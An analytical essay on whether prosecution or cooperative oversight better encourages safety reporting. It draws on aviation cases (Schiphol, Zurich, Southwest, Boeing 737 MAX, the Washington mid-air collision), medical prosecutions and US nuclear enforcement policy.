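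The increase in reports lasted. The regulator received 3,617 reports in 2002, and Christensen gives an average of about 3,700 a year up to March 2007. The effect of a publicity campaign alone would probably have worn off by then.

### Three controllers on trial at Schiphol

On 10 December 1998, a truck was towing a Boeing 747 across a runway in fog at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. An assistant controller misjudged the tow's position and had no ground radar screen to check it on. A trainee controller who did have a screen saw the tow at the edge of the runway, assumed it had finished crossing and cleared a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 for take-off. The trainee's coach was also supervising the tower. The Delta pilots saw the 747 in front of them and stopped in time.

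SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* describes the aftermath of the incident. LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organisation, published its own investigation within three months. Its 23 recommendations all concerned matters such as equipment, staffing and coaching. One problem was a new panel with ambiguous buttons for the lights that stop traffic at the runway's edge. But the Delta captain had also reported the incident to the aviation police (Brüggen and Smeitink, 2014), and two years later a prosecutor charged the trainee, the coach and the assistant with providing air traffic control dangerously.

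The first judge acquitted the assistant and fined the other two about $450 each, with 20 days in jail as the alternative. Both sides appealed. In November 2002 a higher court found all three guilty but imposed no penalty. The court treated the offence as an infringement, for which Dutch law presumes blame, so the controllers could escape conviction only by showing that they were entirely blameless. The judges accepted that the tower's equipment had been less than optimal. Without a penalty, the controllers could not appeal again.

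Job Brüggen, LVNL's safety manager, later said that controllers in the tower reacted by refusing to report, and one attitude he recalled was "I'm not going to write myself a ticket". According to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium*, the number of serious incidents that LVNL reported about itself roughly halved.

### Checking the Dutch figures

Moxon reported in *Flight International* that Eurocontrol soon cited the halving of reports when calling for legal protection for controllers. SKYbrary also gives the 50 percent figure. These accounts all appear to rely on LVNL, which employed the defendants and was furious about the trial. LVNL (2024) calls this one of the few reported cases of an air traffic organisation showing such an effect.

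It is also unclear what caused the fall in reports. Houtman (2009), in *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code*, charts LVNL's reports from 1999 to 2008 and attributes a dip to the sentencing, but the dip came in 2001, the year before the final verdict. SKYbrary dates the first trial to August 2001, while Brüggen and Smeitink put it in 2000. If controllers stopped reporting when prosecutors brought charges, they did so before the court's leniency in 2002 could have reassured them.

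Reports may also have fallen because the tower became safer, since LVNL had begun fixing the problems its investigators found. Chance is a less likely explanation, though the numbers are small. The scale on Brüggen and Smeitink's chart of incidents caused by controllers stops at 45 a year. A drop from 40 to 20, for example, would be about two and a half times the typical random variation of roughly eight. Brüggen and Smeitink say reporting took about five years to recover.

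Houtman also asked two Dutch airlines whether their pilots had reported fewer incidents because of judicial investigations into crews after accidents. One of these investigations led to a prosecution. Neither airline found a drop in reporting as a result. Houtman suggests that controllers may react more strongly because they see many colleagues during a shift, while pilots work with one or two. Flight recorders may also help explain the difference, because the people he interviewed tended to report events that a recorder would reveal anyway, and a pilot can hide less from a recorder than a controller could hide from a manager in 2001.

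Houtman's interviewees seldom gave fear of prosecution as their first reason for staying silent. They also mentioned shame and the trouble of filing a report. Houtman, who spent about 20 years in the aviation police before joining LVNL, still considers it proven that judicial investigations reduce reporting, because interviewees saw the courts as a threat. Their answers are good evidence of fear, but the airlines' experience suggests that frightened people sometimes keep reporting.

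### When Dutch prosecutors step in

The Dutch government had to write new rules to implement a 2003 European directive on incident reporting. The psychologist Patrick Hudson advised it to copy Denmark's broad immunity. In *Drawing the Line*, he argued that there was no evidence that the threat of criminal proceedings makes aviation professionals more careful. The Netherlands chose a narrower protection, which, according to LVNL, took effect in January 2007.

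Reports now go to an office in the transport inspectorate. The office passes a report to prosecutors only if it suspects intent or gross negligence. It discusses borderline cases with prosecutors and the industry four times a year. Prosecutors can't use a report as evidence against the person who wrote it, though they can use it against others. Prosecutors need a judge's permission to obtain a company's internal safety investigation.

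Prosecutors answer their critics by saying they rarely charge anyone in commercial aviation. In *Reconciling Criminal Law Enforcement with Just Culture*, van Bijsterveldt and Verhaegh (2023) describe the policy they apply at the Dutch prosecution service. The service prosecutes airlines, air traffic control and their staff only for intent or gross negligence, and only after an accident, a serious incident, real danger or persistent violations. The paper's charts for 2020 to 2022 show 10 cases in major commercial aviation, mainly about alcohol, and 46 among private pilots and small operators. LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organisation, says there have been no commercial prosecutions for more than ten years, so it presumably doesn't count the alcohol cases.

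Astrid Nienhuis, who prosecuted the Schiphol controllers, still defends the case. She says that LVNL was trying to keep the police and the courts out, and that the trial was a solid start for just culture. LVNL now tells the prosecutors about serious incidents itself and later sends them its conclusions, which it might never have agreed to do without the trial. Even if so, the trial reduced reporting for years, and talks between LVNL and the prosecutors might have achieved the same result.

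Keeping reports away from prosecutors can also leave a danger in place. A 77-year-old private pilot once took off from a taxiway with two passengers and barely cleared an aircraft with 11 people on board. The inspectorate's office saw no gross negligence in the report and did not pass it to prosecutors. The regulator saw no way to intervene. More than a year later, after a second report about a dangerous landing, the office alerted the prosecutors. They offered the pilot a flying assessment, but he gave up his licence instead.

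Prosecutors pay close attention to how private pilots behave after the event. After one near collision, they dropped the case on condition that the pilot hold a session at his flying club about what he had learned. For *Being Offered an Alternative to Prosecution*, Couteaux (2023) interviewed pilots who had received such offers. They thought sharing the lessons was more fitting than a fine they would soon forget. Another pilot flew a dangerous approach, dismissed the airport manager's questions and later blamed a bird strike, which the judge did not believe. He was fined €2,000, half of it suspended.

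No Dutch prosecutor can promise that a case will never reach court, because someone harmed by an event can ask a court to order a prosecution. The 2007 rules do not change that right.

### Swiss trials without injuries

Under Article 237 of the Swiss penal code, a person who endangers public traffic, even through negligence, can go to prison for up to three years. Prosecutors used this law against three controllers after incidents in which nobody was hurt. The table is based on Hummel and Baumgartner's *Just Culture in Switzerland* (2023), except for the first verdict in the 2012 case, which comes from the magazine *Flying*.

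| Incident | Earlier decisions | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March 2011: two airliners began take-offs on crossing runways at Zurich, and one stopped | Acquitted in 2016, convicted on appeal in 2018 | Acquitted after a Federal Court ruling in 2019 |
| August 2012: an airliner and a light aircraft came close to colliding at Zurich | Convicted | Acquitted in 2021 |
| April 2013: two airliners came too close in the air south-east of Zurich | Prosecutor's fine of 20,000 francs, then a conviction in court | Conviction upheld in 2019, with a smaller fine |

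Hummel, the controller in the first case, lost his place in the tower two weeks after the incident and did not begin training to return until 2021. The prosecutor based the charges on the accident investigators' public report. The Federal Court's ruling depended mainly on how much danger there had been, so it gave other controllers little guidance on what counts as negligence. Meanwhile, the airport and the air traffic service made 21 changes, including moving most test flights of navigation equipment to the night.

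Whether Swiss controllers now report less is unknown. Hummel and Baumgartner give no reporting figures. When controllers' and pilots' unions protested against the convictions, the American controllers' union pointed to more than 165,000 reports filed under its own protected programme since 2010. That figure shows how many reports a protected programme can collect, but it does not measure reporting by Swiss controllers.

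Staying silent would have done little to protect the defendants at Schiphol or in the 2011 Zurich case. At Schiphol the Delta captain went to the police, and journalists were asking for interviews about the Zurich take-offs before the controller's report had been filed. A colleague who weighed only their own risk might conclude that reporting adds little to it when there are witnesses. But a controller gains almost nothing from reporting a near miss that nobody else noticed, so even a slight fear of spending eight years in the courts could be enough to keep them silent.

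This calculation changes when people die. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the same air traffic service over a mid-air collision that killed 71 people, most of them Russian children. DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) reports that three were managers, who received suspended sentences. As with the Rio–Paris crash, the collision could not be hidden.

### What EU law leaves to prosecutors

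Under EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, authorities may not start proceedings over an unintentional violation that they know about only because somebody reported it, and employers may not penalise staff for what they report. National databases leave out reporters' names. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk.

The rule against starting proceedings applies "without prejudice to applicable national criminal law". A prosecutor who reads about an incident in a newspaper can therefore open a case, and national law determines how far the prosecutor may use the report itself. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Network of European aviation prosecutors* notes that the regulation encourages countries to apply just culture in their criminal law but doesn't oblige them to. Countries must arrange in advance how their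 aviation and judicial authorities will cooperate, as the Netherlands does with its system for filtering reports. Countries may also give reporters more protection than the regulation requires, as Denmark does.

The EU has only limited powers over criminal law, and many countries protect the independence of their prosecutors. FlightGlobal's *Eurocontrol wants to spread an open incident reporting system across Europe* describes another objection, that if aviation got special protection, other professions would demand the same and force countries to rewrite their penal codes. When the Swiss parliament asked about extending just culture to hospitals, nuclear plants and public transport, the government answered in 2022 that each sector should have its own rules.

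A master's thesis by Ularescu concluded that criminal law continues to hinder just culture in many member states. Bjørn and Grønlykke interviewed 13 European airline captains and found that they generally liked the idea of just culture, but that its potential for reporting was still unrealised. Neither study measured whether the regulation had changed the number of reports.

### A nurse and a doctor

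In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, mistakenly took a paralysing drug instead of a sedative from an automated cabinet and gave it to a patient, who died. Vaught admitted the error to the hospital at once. The hospital did not tell state regulators, and federal inspectors learned of it from an anonymous tip in 2018. Prosecutors argued that Vaught had overlooked several warnings, including one on the vial. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

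Nurses' organisations warned that colleagues would hide their mistakes. The case gave nurses a reason to do so, because the state prosecuted the person who had spoken up and charged nobody over the hospital's failure to report. In other industries, prosecutors have charged people with misleading regulators, including a Boeing pilot and some nuclear engineers. It is hard to establish whether American nurses became more secretive, because the United States has no complete national count of hospital incident reports.

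Jack Adcock, a six-year-old boy, died of sepsis in Leicester, England, in 2011 while in the care of Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician. She had missed signs of how ill he was, on a day when the ward was short of doctors and the computer system had failed. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015, and she received a suspended prison sentence. A tribunal suspended her from practice, but the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, went to court to have her struck off the register and succeeded in January 2018. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in August.

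Many doctors believed that prosecutors had used the notes Bawa-Garba wrote about her mistakes for her training. Her defence organisation said her training portfolio was not part of the evidence before the jury. The rumour may have done as much harm as the conviction, because trainees have to write such notes and some now thought it safer to leave things out. In 2018 a government review led by the surgeon Norman Williams recommended removing regulators' power to demand these notes.

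In a British Medical Association survey that year, more than nine in ten doctors said they sometimes or often feared making an error, and about half said they practised defensively. The survey had no comparison group of doctors who had never heard of the case, and doctors who fear making an error may still be willing to report one. Reports to the national incident system in England kept rising after 2018 and passed two million a year, which is evidence against a general collapse in reporting. But most of those reports describe events that caused no harm, so the total could have risen even if doctors had become less candid about their most serious mistakes.

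## Does cooperation let companies hide problems?

Prosecuting people for honest mistakes can stop their colleagues from reporting problems, but leniency has risks too. A company that expects forgiveness may report a problem without fixing it, or its regulator may not want to hear about the problem. Critics of cooperative oversight can point to three different failures, at Southwest Airlines, at Boeing and in the air traffic system around Washington.

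### Southwest's missed inspections

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to inspect older 737s for cracks every 4,500 flights. On 14 March 2007 Southwest discovered that it had missed these inspections on dozens of aircraft, and it told the FAA the next day.

Calvin Scovel, the transport department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, told Congress in *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs* (Scovel, 2008) that 46 Southwest aircraft had made more than 60,000 flights without the inspections. The flights took place over as long as nine months and carried about six million passengers. The airline should have grounded the aircraft at once, and any FAA inspector who knew of the problem should have made sure that it did. Instead, the FAA supervisor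 in charge of Southwest's maintenance encouraged the airline to file a voluntary disclosure and let it keep flying the aircraft. They made another 1,451 flights in the nine days after Southwest told him. When the airline inspected them, it found cracks in five.

The supervisor was using the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. It covers companies, while NASA's system protects individual pilots and controllers. If the FAA accepts a disclosure, it sends the company a letter instead of fining it. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021) lists the conditions for acceptance, which were much the same in 2007. The table compares them with Scovel's findings.

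| Condition for waiving the penalty | What happened at Southwest |
|---|---|
| The company reports the violation as soon as it detects it, before the FAA learns of it another way | It told the FAA the next day |
| The violation is inadvertent | The missed inspections may have been, but the airline knew about them during the 1,451 later flights |
| The violation raises no doubt about whether the company is fit to operate | The FAA had already accepted several disclosures of missed safety directives |
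| The company stops the violation immediately | It stated on 19 March that it had, but some of the aircraft flew until 23 March |
| The company plans a thorough fix and audits itself afterwards | It counselled staff and planned to add one employee, then reported five more violations within a year |

Southwest met the first condition, so the programme brought the violation to the FAA's attention as intended. It failed afterwards, when the supervisor accepted a few counselling sessions as a fix. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, r is what a company pays for reporting. The FAA had waived the fine, so r consisted almost entirely of the cost of stopping the flights and fixing the cause. The supervisor's decision cut r to almost nothing, so Southwest could afford to keep missing inspections and reporting the violations.

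Two FAA inspectors exposed the arrangement. At Chicago's Midway airport on 22 March 2007, one of them saw a mechanic repairing a crack on an aircraft that he believed Southwest had reported as grounded. A colleague told him the supervisor had given the airline permission to fly. One of the two inspectors had raised concerns about Southwest's handling of safety directives as early as 2003, and since 2006 had urged the FAA to review the airline's whole system. Inspectors were supposed to do this review every five years but had last done it in 1999.

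After one of the whistleblowers spoke up, the FAA received a vague, anonymous complaint about him. It was never substantiated, but the FAA took him off oversight duties for five months. The supervisor admitted letting the aircraft fly and told reviewers he had feared that grounding them would hurt the agency politically. The FAA moved him to another office. By April 2007 an internal review had found that he condoned the flights, yet the FAA took no enforcement action against Southwest until November. According to ABC News' *Inspectors*, the whistleblower Bobby Boutris wrote that the agency tightened its oversight only after congressional investigators began asking questions.

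Southwest and the FAA had close relations. The airline's manager for disclosures had been an FAA inspector reporting to that same supervisor, and had moved between the two jobs in two weeks. The inspector general adds in *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (Scovel, 2008) that since 2003 the FAA had officially defined its customers as the companies it certified, which left out passengers.

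In March 2008 the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, the largest ever against an airline. Southwest called the inspections redundant and said the matter was "never a safety of flight issue", according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Hits Southwest Airlines with Record $10.2 Million Proposed Fine* (2008). In the 2009 settlement reproduced by AviationPros, the airline agreed to pay $7.5 million, or about $125 for each flight without an inspection. It would owe another $7.5 million if it failed to make 13 changes, including rewriting its manuals and giving FAA inspectors better access to maintenance records.

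The FAA resisted two of Scovel's eight recommendations: to rotate supervisors between airlines and to set up an independent body to investigate FAA employees' safety concerns. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2010), which handles federal whistleblowers' complaints, announced that investigators had confirmed a second case in which the FAA let Southwest disclose a missed directive and keep flying the aircraft.

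The U.S. Congress then wrote several of the reforms into a 2012 law. Inspectors must check that an airline is fixing the cause of a violation, and a supervisor must review each disclosure after the inspector does. For two years after leaving the FAA, inspectors can't represent an airline they oversaw in its dealings with the agency. The law also created a whistleblower office whose director can investigate complaints without the FAA's permission.

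These rules address what went wrong, though a supervisor's review would not have helped much in 2007 because the supervisor was the problem. Rotation was the remedy for that, but the FAA had rejected it.

### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

Southwest told the FAA about its violation, but Boeing withheld information from part of the FAA about the 737 MAX, an aircraft Boeing had helped to certify.

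The FAA can't check every part of a new design. In 2019 its office for manufacturers had 818 inspection staff, according to a 2020 audit by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The FAA therefore delegates much of the work to engineers who test and approve parts of the design on its behalf while the manufacturer employs and pays them. The House transport committee's final report on the MAX, published in September 2020, cites a survey that Boeing ran in 2016. Of the delegated engineers who answered, 39 percent perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

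The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose back down. At first it activated only in sharp turns at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. A single faulty sensor could trigger it.

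Boeing told the FAA staff who judged the aircraft's airworthiness about the change, but not the separate FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, dealt with that group. In November 2016 he saw MCAS act at low speed in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. He did not correct what he had told them, and two months later he reminded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2017 the FAA ruled that pilots of older 737s could move to the MAX after a computer course.

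Boeing had a large financial stake in that ruling. It had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training, and Southwest's first order was for 150 aircraft.

A faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. The House committee also found that Boeing had known since 2017 that the alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the aircraft. One of the engineers acting for the FAA agreed to Boeing's plan to wait until 2020 to fix it. Boeing told the FAA about the fault only after the first crash.

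Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement in January 2021. It accepted responsibility for deceiving the FAA's training group and agreed to pay $2.5 billion. Most of that was compensation for airlines, and $500 million was for victims' families. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, the amount prosecutors estimated Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. By Becker's inequality, a fine equal to the gain deters a company only if it is certain to be caught.

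The crashes and the grounding that followed cost Boeing over $20 billion, far more than any fine it was likely to face. The risk of such losses did not lead anyone to speak up in 2016, probably because the people who kept quiet did not expect a crash. For the same reason, heavier fines would probably not have made them speak up either.

Prosecutors charged only one person, Forkner, whom they accused of defrauding the airlines that bought the MAX. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change and that the government was using him as a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Texas acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours. The main evidence was his candid message to a colleague, and other employees may have concluded that they should not put such things in writing.

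The case against the company lasted much longer. On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's term ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* gives the cause as four missing bolts, which were already absent when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The later steps were these:

- In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud.
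- In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor.
- In December 2024 the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the plea deal, partly because of the terms for choosing the monitor.
- In May 2025 prosecutors agreed to drop the charge. In return Boeing would pay or invest about $1.1 billion, including a second criminal fine of $243.6 million, and it would hire a compliance consultant in place of the monitor.
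- In November 2025 O'Connor dismissed the case at the prosecutors' request, although he disagreed with them, as Wicho (2025), in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*, recounts.

Relatives of the dead asked an appeals court to revive the case. In September 2026, payments were about to start from the $444.5 million that the last agreement set aside for the victims' estates, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026). That is about $1.3 million for each person killed.

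Supporters of punishment can fairly say that nobody has ever tested a serious penalty for this concealment. Boeing avoided a conviction, and its two criminal fines came to only about twice what prosecutors estimated it had saved. But the case also shows that such a penalty is hard to impose. A company's knowledge is scattered among its employees, and here some of the FAA's staff knew what others did not. Prosecutors had to prove what one pilot intended, and the jury acquitted him.

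### Warnings that nobody acted on

Before the January 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport, pilots and controllers had reported the danger and instruments had recorded it. The NTSB initially counted 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft from October 2021 to December 2024, according to FlightGlobal, and FLYING notes that 85 of them were extremely close. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the data came from a voluntary safety reporting system that the FAA could have consulted at any time.

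The FAA had also not acted on a recommendation to move or remove Route 4, the helicopter route along the Potomac. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* describes how the recommendation came from a working group on helicopter traffic, formed because of an earlier near miss in which an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abandon its landing. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter on Route 4 hit an airliner on its final approach to runway 33.

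Homendy testified to Congress about the last two minutes before the collision. One controller was handling both the helicopters and the airliners, with up to 12 aircraft on his frequency. He told the helicopter crew that the airliner was circling to runway 33, but because of poor reception they did not hear the word "circling". About 20 seconds before the collision he told them to pass behind it, but the helicopter's own microphone blocked the start of the instruction. The crew twice said that they could see the airliner.

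The tower had enough staff to split the job between two controllers, but the supervisor had not done so. The tower's procedures gave controllers no guidance on when to ask for relief. In some European countries, a prosecutor might have charged this controller, but a trial would have dealt very little with the route.

In January 2026 the NTSB adopted 75 findings and 50 recommendations. It found that the probable cause included the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway's approach path, and its failures to review the routes and available data regularly and to act on recommendations it had received. The NTSB also faulted the army, which had no programme for monitoring flight data from its helicopters near major airports and took little part in reporting systems. Its helicopters routinely flew above the altitude limits on their routes, and its safety managers did not notice.

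The FAA acted quickly once people had died. It closed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 after the NTSB's urgent recommendations of March 2025 and issued a rule with wider restrictions in January 2026. In July 2026, Homendy was still pressing for action on the remaining recommendations (*Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, 2026).

This failure is awkward for both sides of the debate. Nobody hid the close calls, so a penalty for concealment would not have applied. Protected reporting worked as intended but did not prevent the collision. The FAA sets the helicopter routes and runs the tower, so it was overseeing itself. An airline that ignored such data would have had to answer to a regulator, but the NTSB can only make recommendations to the FAA.

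### The Compliance Program

The FAA formalised its preference for cooperation in June 2015, with a policy now called the Compliance Program. Previously, an inspector who wanted to settle a violation informally had to satisfy eight criteria and then show that the risk was low. Officials in three of the seven field offices that GAO interviewed said this process pushed them towards enforcement. Inspectors can now choose a "compliance action", such as training, counselling or a change of procedure, for any company or person who is willing and able to comply. They must still refer a case for legal enforcement if the conduct was intentional or reckless, if it created an unacceptable risk, or if the violator failed to complete an earlier correction.

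GAO's 2020 audit compared the four years before the change with the four years after it. The table shows how many enforcement actions FAA offices closed.

| FAA office | 2012 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight Standards (airlines, pilots, mechanics) | 4,998 | 881 | −82% |
| Hazardous materials | 1,788 | 578 | −68% |
| Drug and alcohol testing | 1,289 | 345 | −73% |
| Aircraft certification (manufacturers) | 280 | 28 | −90% |
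| All seven offices, including three not listed | 9,079 | 2,661 | −71% |

Most of the fall in punishments was in warning letters and letters of correction, which dropped from over 6,000 a year to under 2,000. Fines and licence suspensions fell only slightly. The median fine stayed at $5,000 to $6,000, and the median suspension rose from 60 to 90 days. The FAA had mainly stopped sending letters to people it would not have fined.

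GAO could not establish whether the policy made flying safer or companies more honest, because the FAA had not tried to find out. Three of its eight offices were evaluating the programme in some way, two planned to, and three had no plans. One office told GAO it already understood the benefits.

FAA officials pointed to a continued fall in fatal accidents, but this is weak evidence of the policy's effect. The decline was already under way when the policy began in 2015, and accidents are too rare to show a change over four years. Counts of compliance actions are no better. The airports office's count rose, and an official there attributed this mainly to inspectors concentrating on particular problems from 2017.

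The auditors also collected opinions. Officials in five of the seven field offices thought compliance had improved, and officials in four thought companies shared information more openly. Eight of 13 industry associations and unions thought the programme was working. These people know the system well, but companies have a reason to like a policy that means fewer penalties.

An airline reported a large number of cases of mechanics installing the wrong parts, and FAA officials said airlines had become more willing to admit such errors. The airline and the FAA traced many of the errors to an overcomplicated parts catalogue, and the airline then reported fewer. The drop could reflect fewer errors or less disclosure, and GAO found no independent count of wrongly installed parts to compare it with.

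But the transport department's inspector general found cases where problems continued under FAA oversight. A maintenance contractor for the airline Allegiant failed to complete required inspections for 20 months, despite compliance actions from FAA inspectors. The inspectors did not escalate, although FAA guidance called for it. In 2020 the inspector general reported another problem at Southwest, which the FAA had let fly for nearly two years while many of its aircraft broke weight and balance rules.

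The FAA has since appointed a council to oversee the programme and collected data from all its offices. GAO reviewed its progress in June 2025 and found that some offices still could not measure whether the programme kept companies in compliance, so the recommendation to evaluate it remains open. GAO (2004) also found that the FAA could not measure the effect of its enforcement when it relied more on penalties, so neither side of the argument has a sound baseline. GAO's 2020 audit left out delegated certification, so it provides no evidence for or against the arrangement at Boeing.

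### Would punishment have found the problems sooner?

Defenders of cooperation answer that a cooperative policy also requires regulators to check and follow up, and that in these cases they failed to do so. The Southwest supervisor broke the disclosure programme's rules. Scovel, his sternest critic, supported self-disclosure in principle and told Congress that he was not advocating a return to relying on fines. The FAA's *Compliance Program* makes the same point about the later policy, which keeps fines and suspensions for those who will not or cannot comply.

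Punishing individuals did not uncover any of the three problems. Southwest reported its missed inspections itself, and two inspectors revealed that the aircraft were still flying. After the Lion Air crash, investigators worked out what MCAS did, three years before prosecutors charged Forkner. At Washington the evidence was already in a database. Even simple checks could uncover problems. In March 2008 Scovel's auditors asked Southwest to confirm its figures, and the airline discovered another aircraft, which had made 889 flights without the crack inspection.

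This reply explains well how the problems came to light, but it treats weak checking as an accident. An inspector who deals with the same airline for years has reasons to avoid a fight with it. In December 2005, more than a year before Southwest's disclosure, an FAA reviewer had found five cases in which the supervisor sent the airline a mild letter when he should have started enforcement. By the logic of Scholz's tit for tat, a company always gains by evading the rules if the regulator keeps cooperating whatever the company does.

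Penalties were also somewhat useful after the facts were known. Southwest would owe $7.5 million if it failed to make the 13 changes, which gave the FAA a way to enforce the follow-up it had neglected in 2007. Prosecutors could similarly revive a charge against Boeing if it broke its agreement, but when they found a breach, they settled for a new agreement.

Leniency sometimes produces no new information. Scovel describes a case at Continental Airlines in which an engine sucked in and killed a mechanic while pilots were running a maintenance procedure. The pilots reported the accident through a programme that protects employees who volunteer information, and their report was accepted. Nobody could have hidden the death, and the NTSB investigates fatal accidents regardless. The FAA's guidance did not exclude fatal accidents from the programme.

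The regulator's own staff often exposed the problems, and they had less protection than the companies they inspected. Scovel found that Northwest Airlines had complained about another inspector who raised safety concerns, and that FAA managers then moved him to office duties. Some of his concerns proved valid. Congress created the whistleblower office in 2012 partly for FAA employees like him, but in 2026 Homendy told Congress that air traffic staff still feared retaliation for speaking up.

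## How nuclear regulation combines protection and penalties

At Southwest, one friendly supervisor could decide what happened after the airline disclosed a violation. A US nuclear plant faces several checks. It must report listed events within hours, and the regulator's inspectors work at every site. The law protects workers who raise concerns, and a private industry body sends its own reviewers. The regulator forgives most small violations if the plant fixes them, and keeps its fines mainly for actual harm, deliberate violations and misleading statements. This approach is close to cooperating first and punishing concealment. The industry has worked this way long enough to have had some serious failures.

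### What a plant has to tell the regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's power reactors, which number fewer than 100. In an emergency, operators must notify the NRC within an hour. They must report lesser events within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event, according to Nuclear News' *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements* (2021). If a running reactor shuts down unexpectedly, for example, the plant has four hours to report it. For most of these events, the plant must also send a written report within 60 days that explains the cause and the remedy.

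Staff record smaller problems, from a leaking valve to a missing signature, in the plant's corrective action programme, a database that gains thousands of entries a year. The NRC's resident inspectors, whose offices are at the plant, read these entries and walk the site. The NRC plans to keep at least two of them at every operating site, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC therefore learns of many near misses by reading the company's own records, while the FAA relies more on voluntary reports.

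Plant logs include only what staff are willing to record. Federal law bars plants and their contractors from punishing workers who raise safety concerns. A worker who loses a job for speaking up can ask the Labor Department for reinstatement and back pay, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can separately fine the company. Workers can also go straight to the NRC, which tries to keep their names from the employer. The NRC calls a workplace where people feel free to raise concerns with their employer or the NRC a safety-conscious work environment.

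### Credit for finding your own violations

The NRC has had a published enforcement policy since 1980 and rewrote it in June 1995 after a year-long review by a team. In the next full revision, published in the Federal Register (1998), the NRC said the 1995 version was meant to emphasize finding problems before they cause an event and to give "greater incentives for strong self-monitoring" when it set fines.

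The NRC then had to decide whether a plant deserves credit when an event reveals a problem. Until December 1996, its policy on small violations treated such a problem as one the plant had identified. The NRC deleted that wording so that leniency would no longer be automatic in these cases. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, since a lower penalty for reporting a burst pipe achieves nothing if an inspector already knows about it. The current policy still allows leniency if the plant showed initiative in tracing the cause.

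In 1999 the NRC went further for power reactors and stopped issuing formal citations for most of the least serious violations if the plant entered them in its corrective action programme, even when an NRC inspector had found them. The commissioners approved the latest version of the policy in November 2025, subject to edits (Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*). The draft they voted on, which the then chairman attached to his vote (Wright, in *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*), keeps this approach. A plant with an adequate programme avoids a citation if it records the violation, restores compliance in a reasonable time and did not break the rule wilfully. The inspector still describes the violation in a report, but the plant doesn't have to reply. A company without an approved programme gets this treatment only for violations it found itself.

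*Palisades Nuclear Plant* (Ziolkowski, 2026) describes a recent case in which inspectors at the Michigan plant found two violations of very low safety significance and the NRC issued no citation for either.

For small violations, the NRC now rewards a plant for having a system that fixes problems, whoever finds them. Managers have less reason to argue with inspectors over these violations, but also less reason to look for them before the inspectors do. For serious violations, it still matters whether the plant finds the problem first. The NRC grades violations from Level I, the worst, to Level IV. The table shows how it normally sets the fine for a Level I or II violation, a wilful Level III violation, or a plant's second serious violation in about two years.

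| | Prompt and thorough repair | Slow or partial repair |
|---|---|---|
| Plant gets credit for finding the problem | No fine | Base fine |
| Plant gets no credit | Base fine | Twice the base fine |

If a plant has had no other serious violation in that period, a non-wilful Level III violation brings a fine only if the repair is poor. A plant can also get credit for a problem that an inspector found if the plant could not reasonably have found it sooner. It can lose credit if it missed earlier chances to find the problem, for example by ignoring a warning that the NRC sent to the whole industry.

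This last rule partly addresses Arlen's worry that strict liability encourages companies not to look, because a plant that ignores the signs pays more when somebody else finds the problem. The rule on missing reports creates the opposite incentive. The NRC does not normally cite a company for failing to report something it did not know about, although it normally does if the company knew the facts but did not realise that it had to report them.

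### Fines for misleading the regulator

This table does not apply to most violations at operating reactors. Inspectors give each finding a colour, from green for very low significance through white and yellow to red. A finding of white or worse usually brings more inspection, and a plant that keeps getting them can be shut down, much as in the enforcement pyramid. The NRC normally considers fines only for violations that had actual consequences, were wilful, or hampered its oversight. Hampering oversight includes giving the NRC inaccurate information and failing to make a required report.

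The NRC sets the fine for the event (F) at zero for most violations but keeps the penalty for concealment (C). It can decline to cite even a wilful violation if the company found it and reported it promptly, a junior employee acted without management's involvement, and the company took strong remedial action. A company therefore has a reason to report an employee who falsified a record. Managers who took part in the falsification can't avoid a citation this way.

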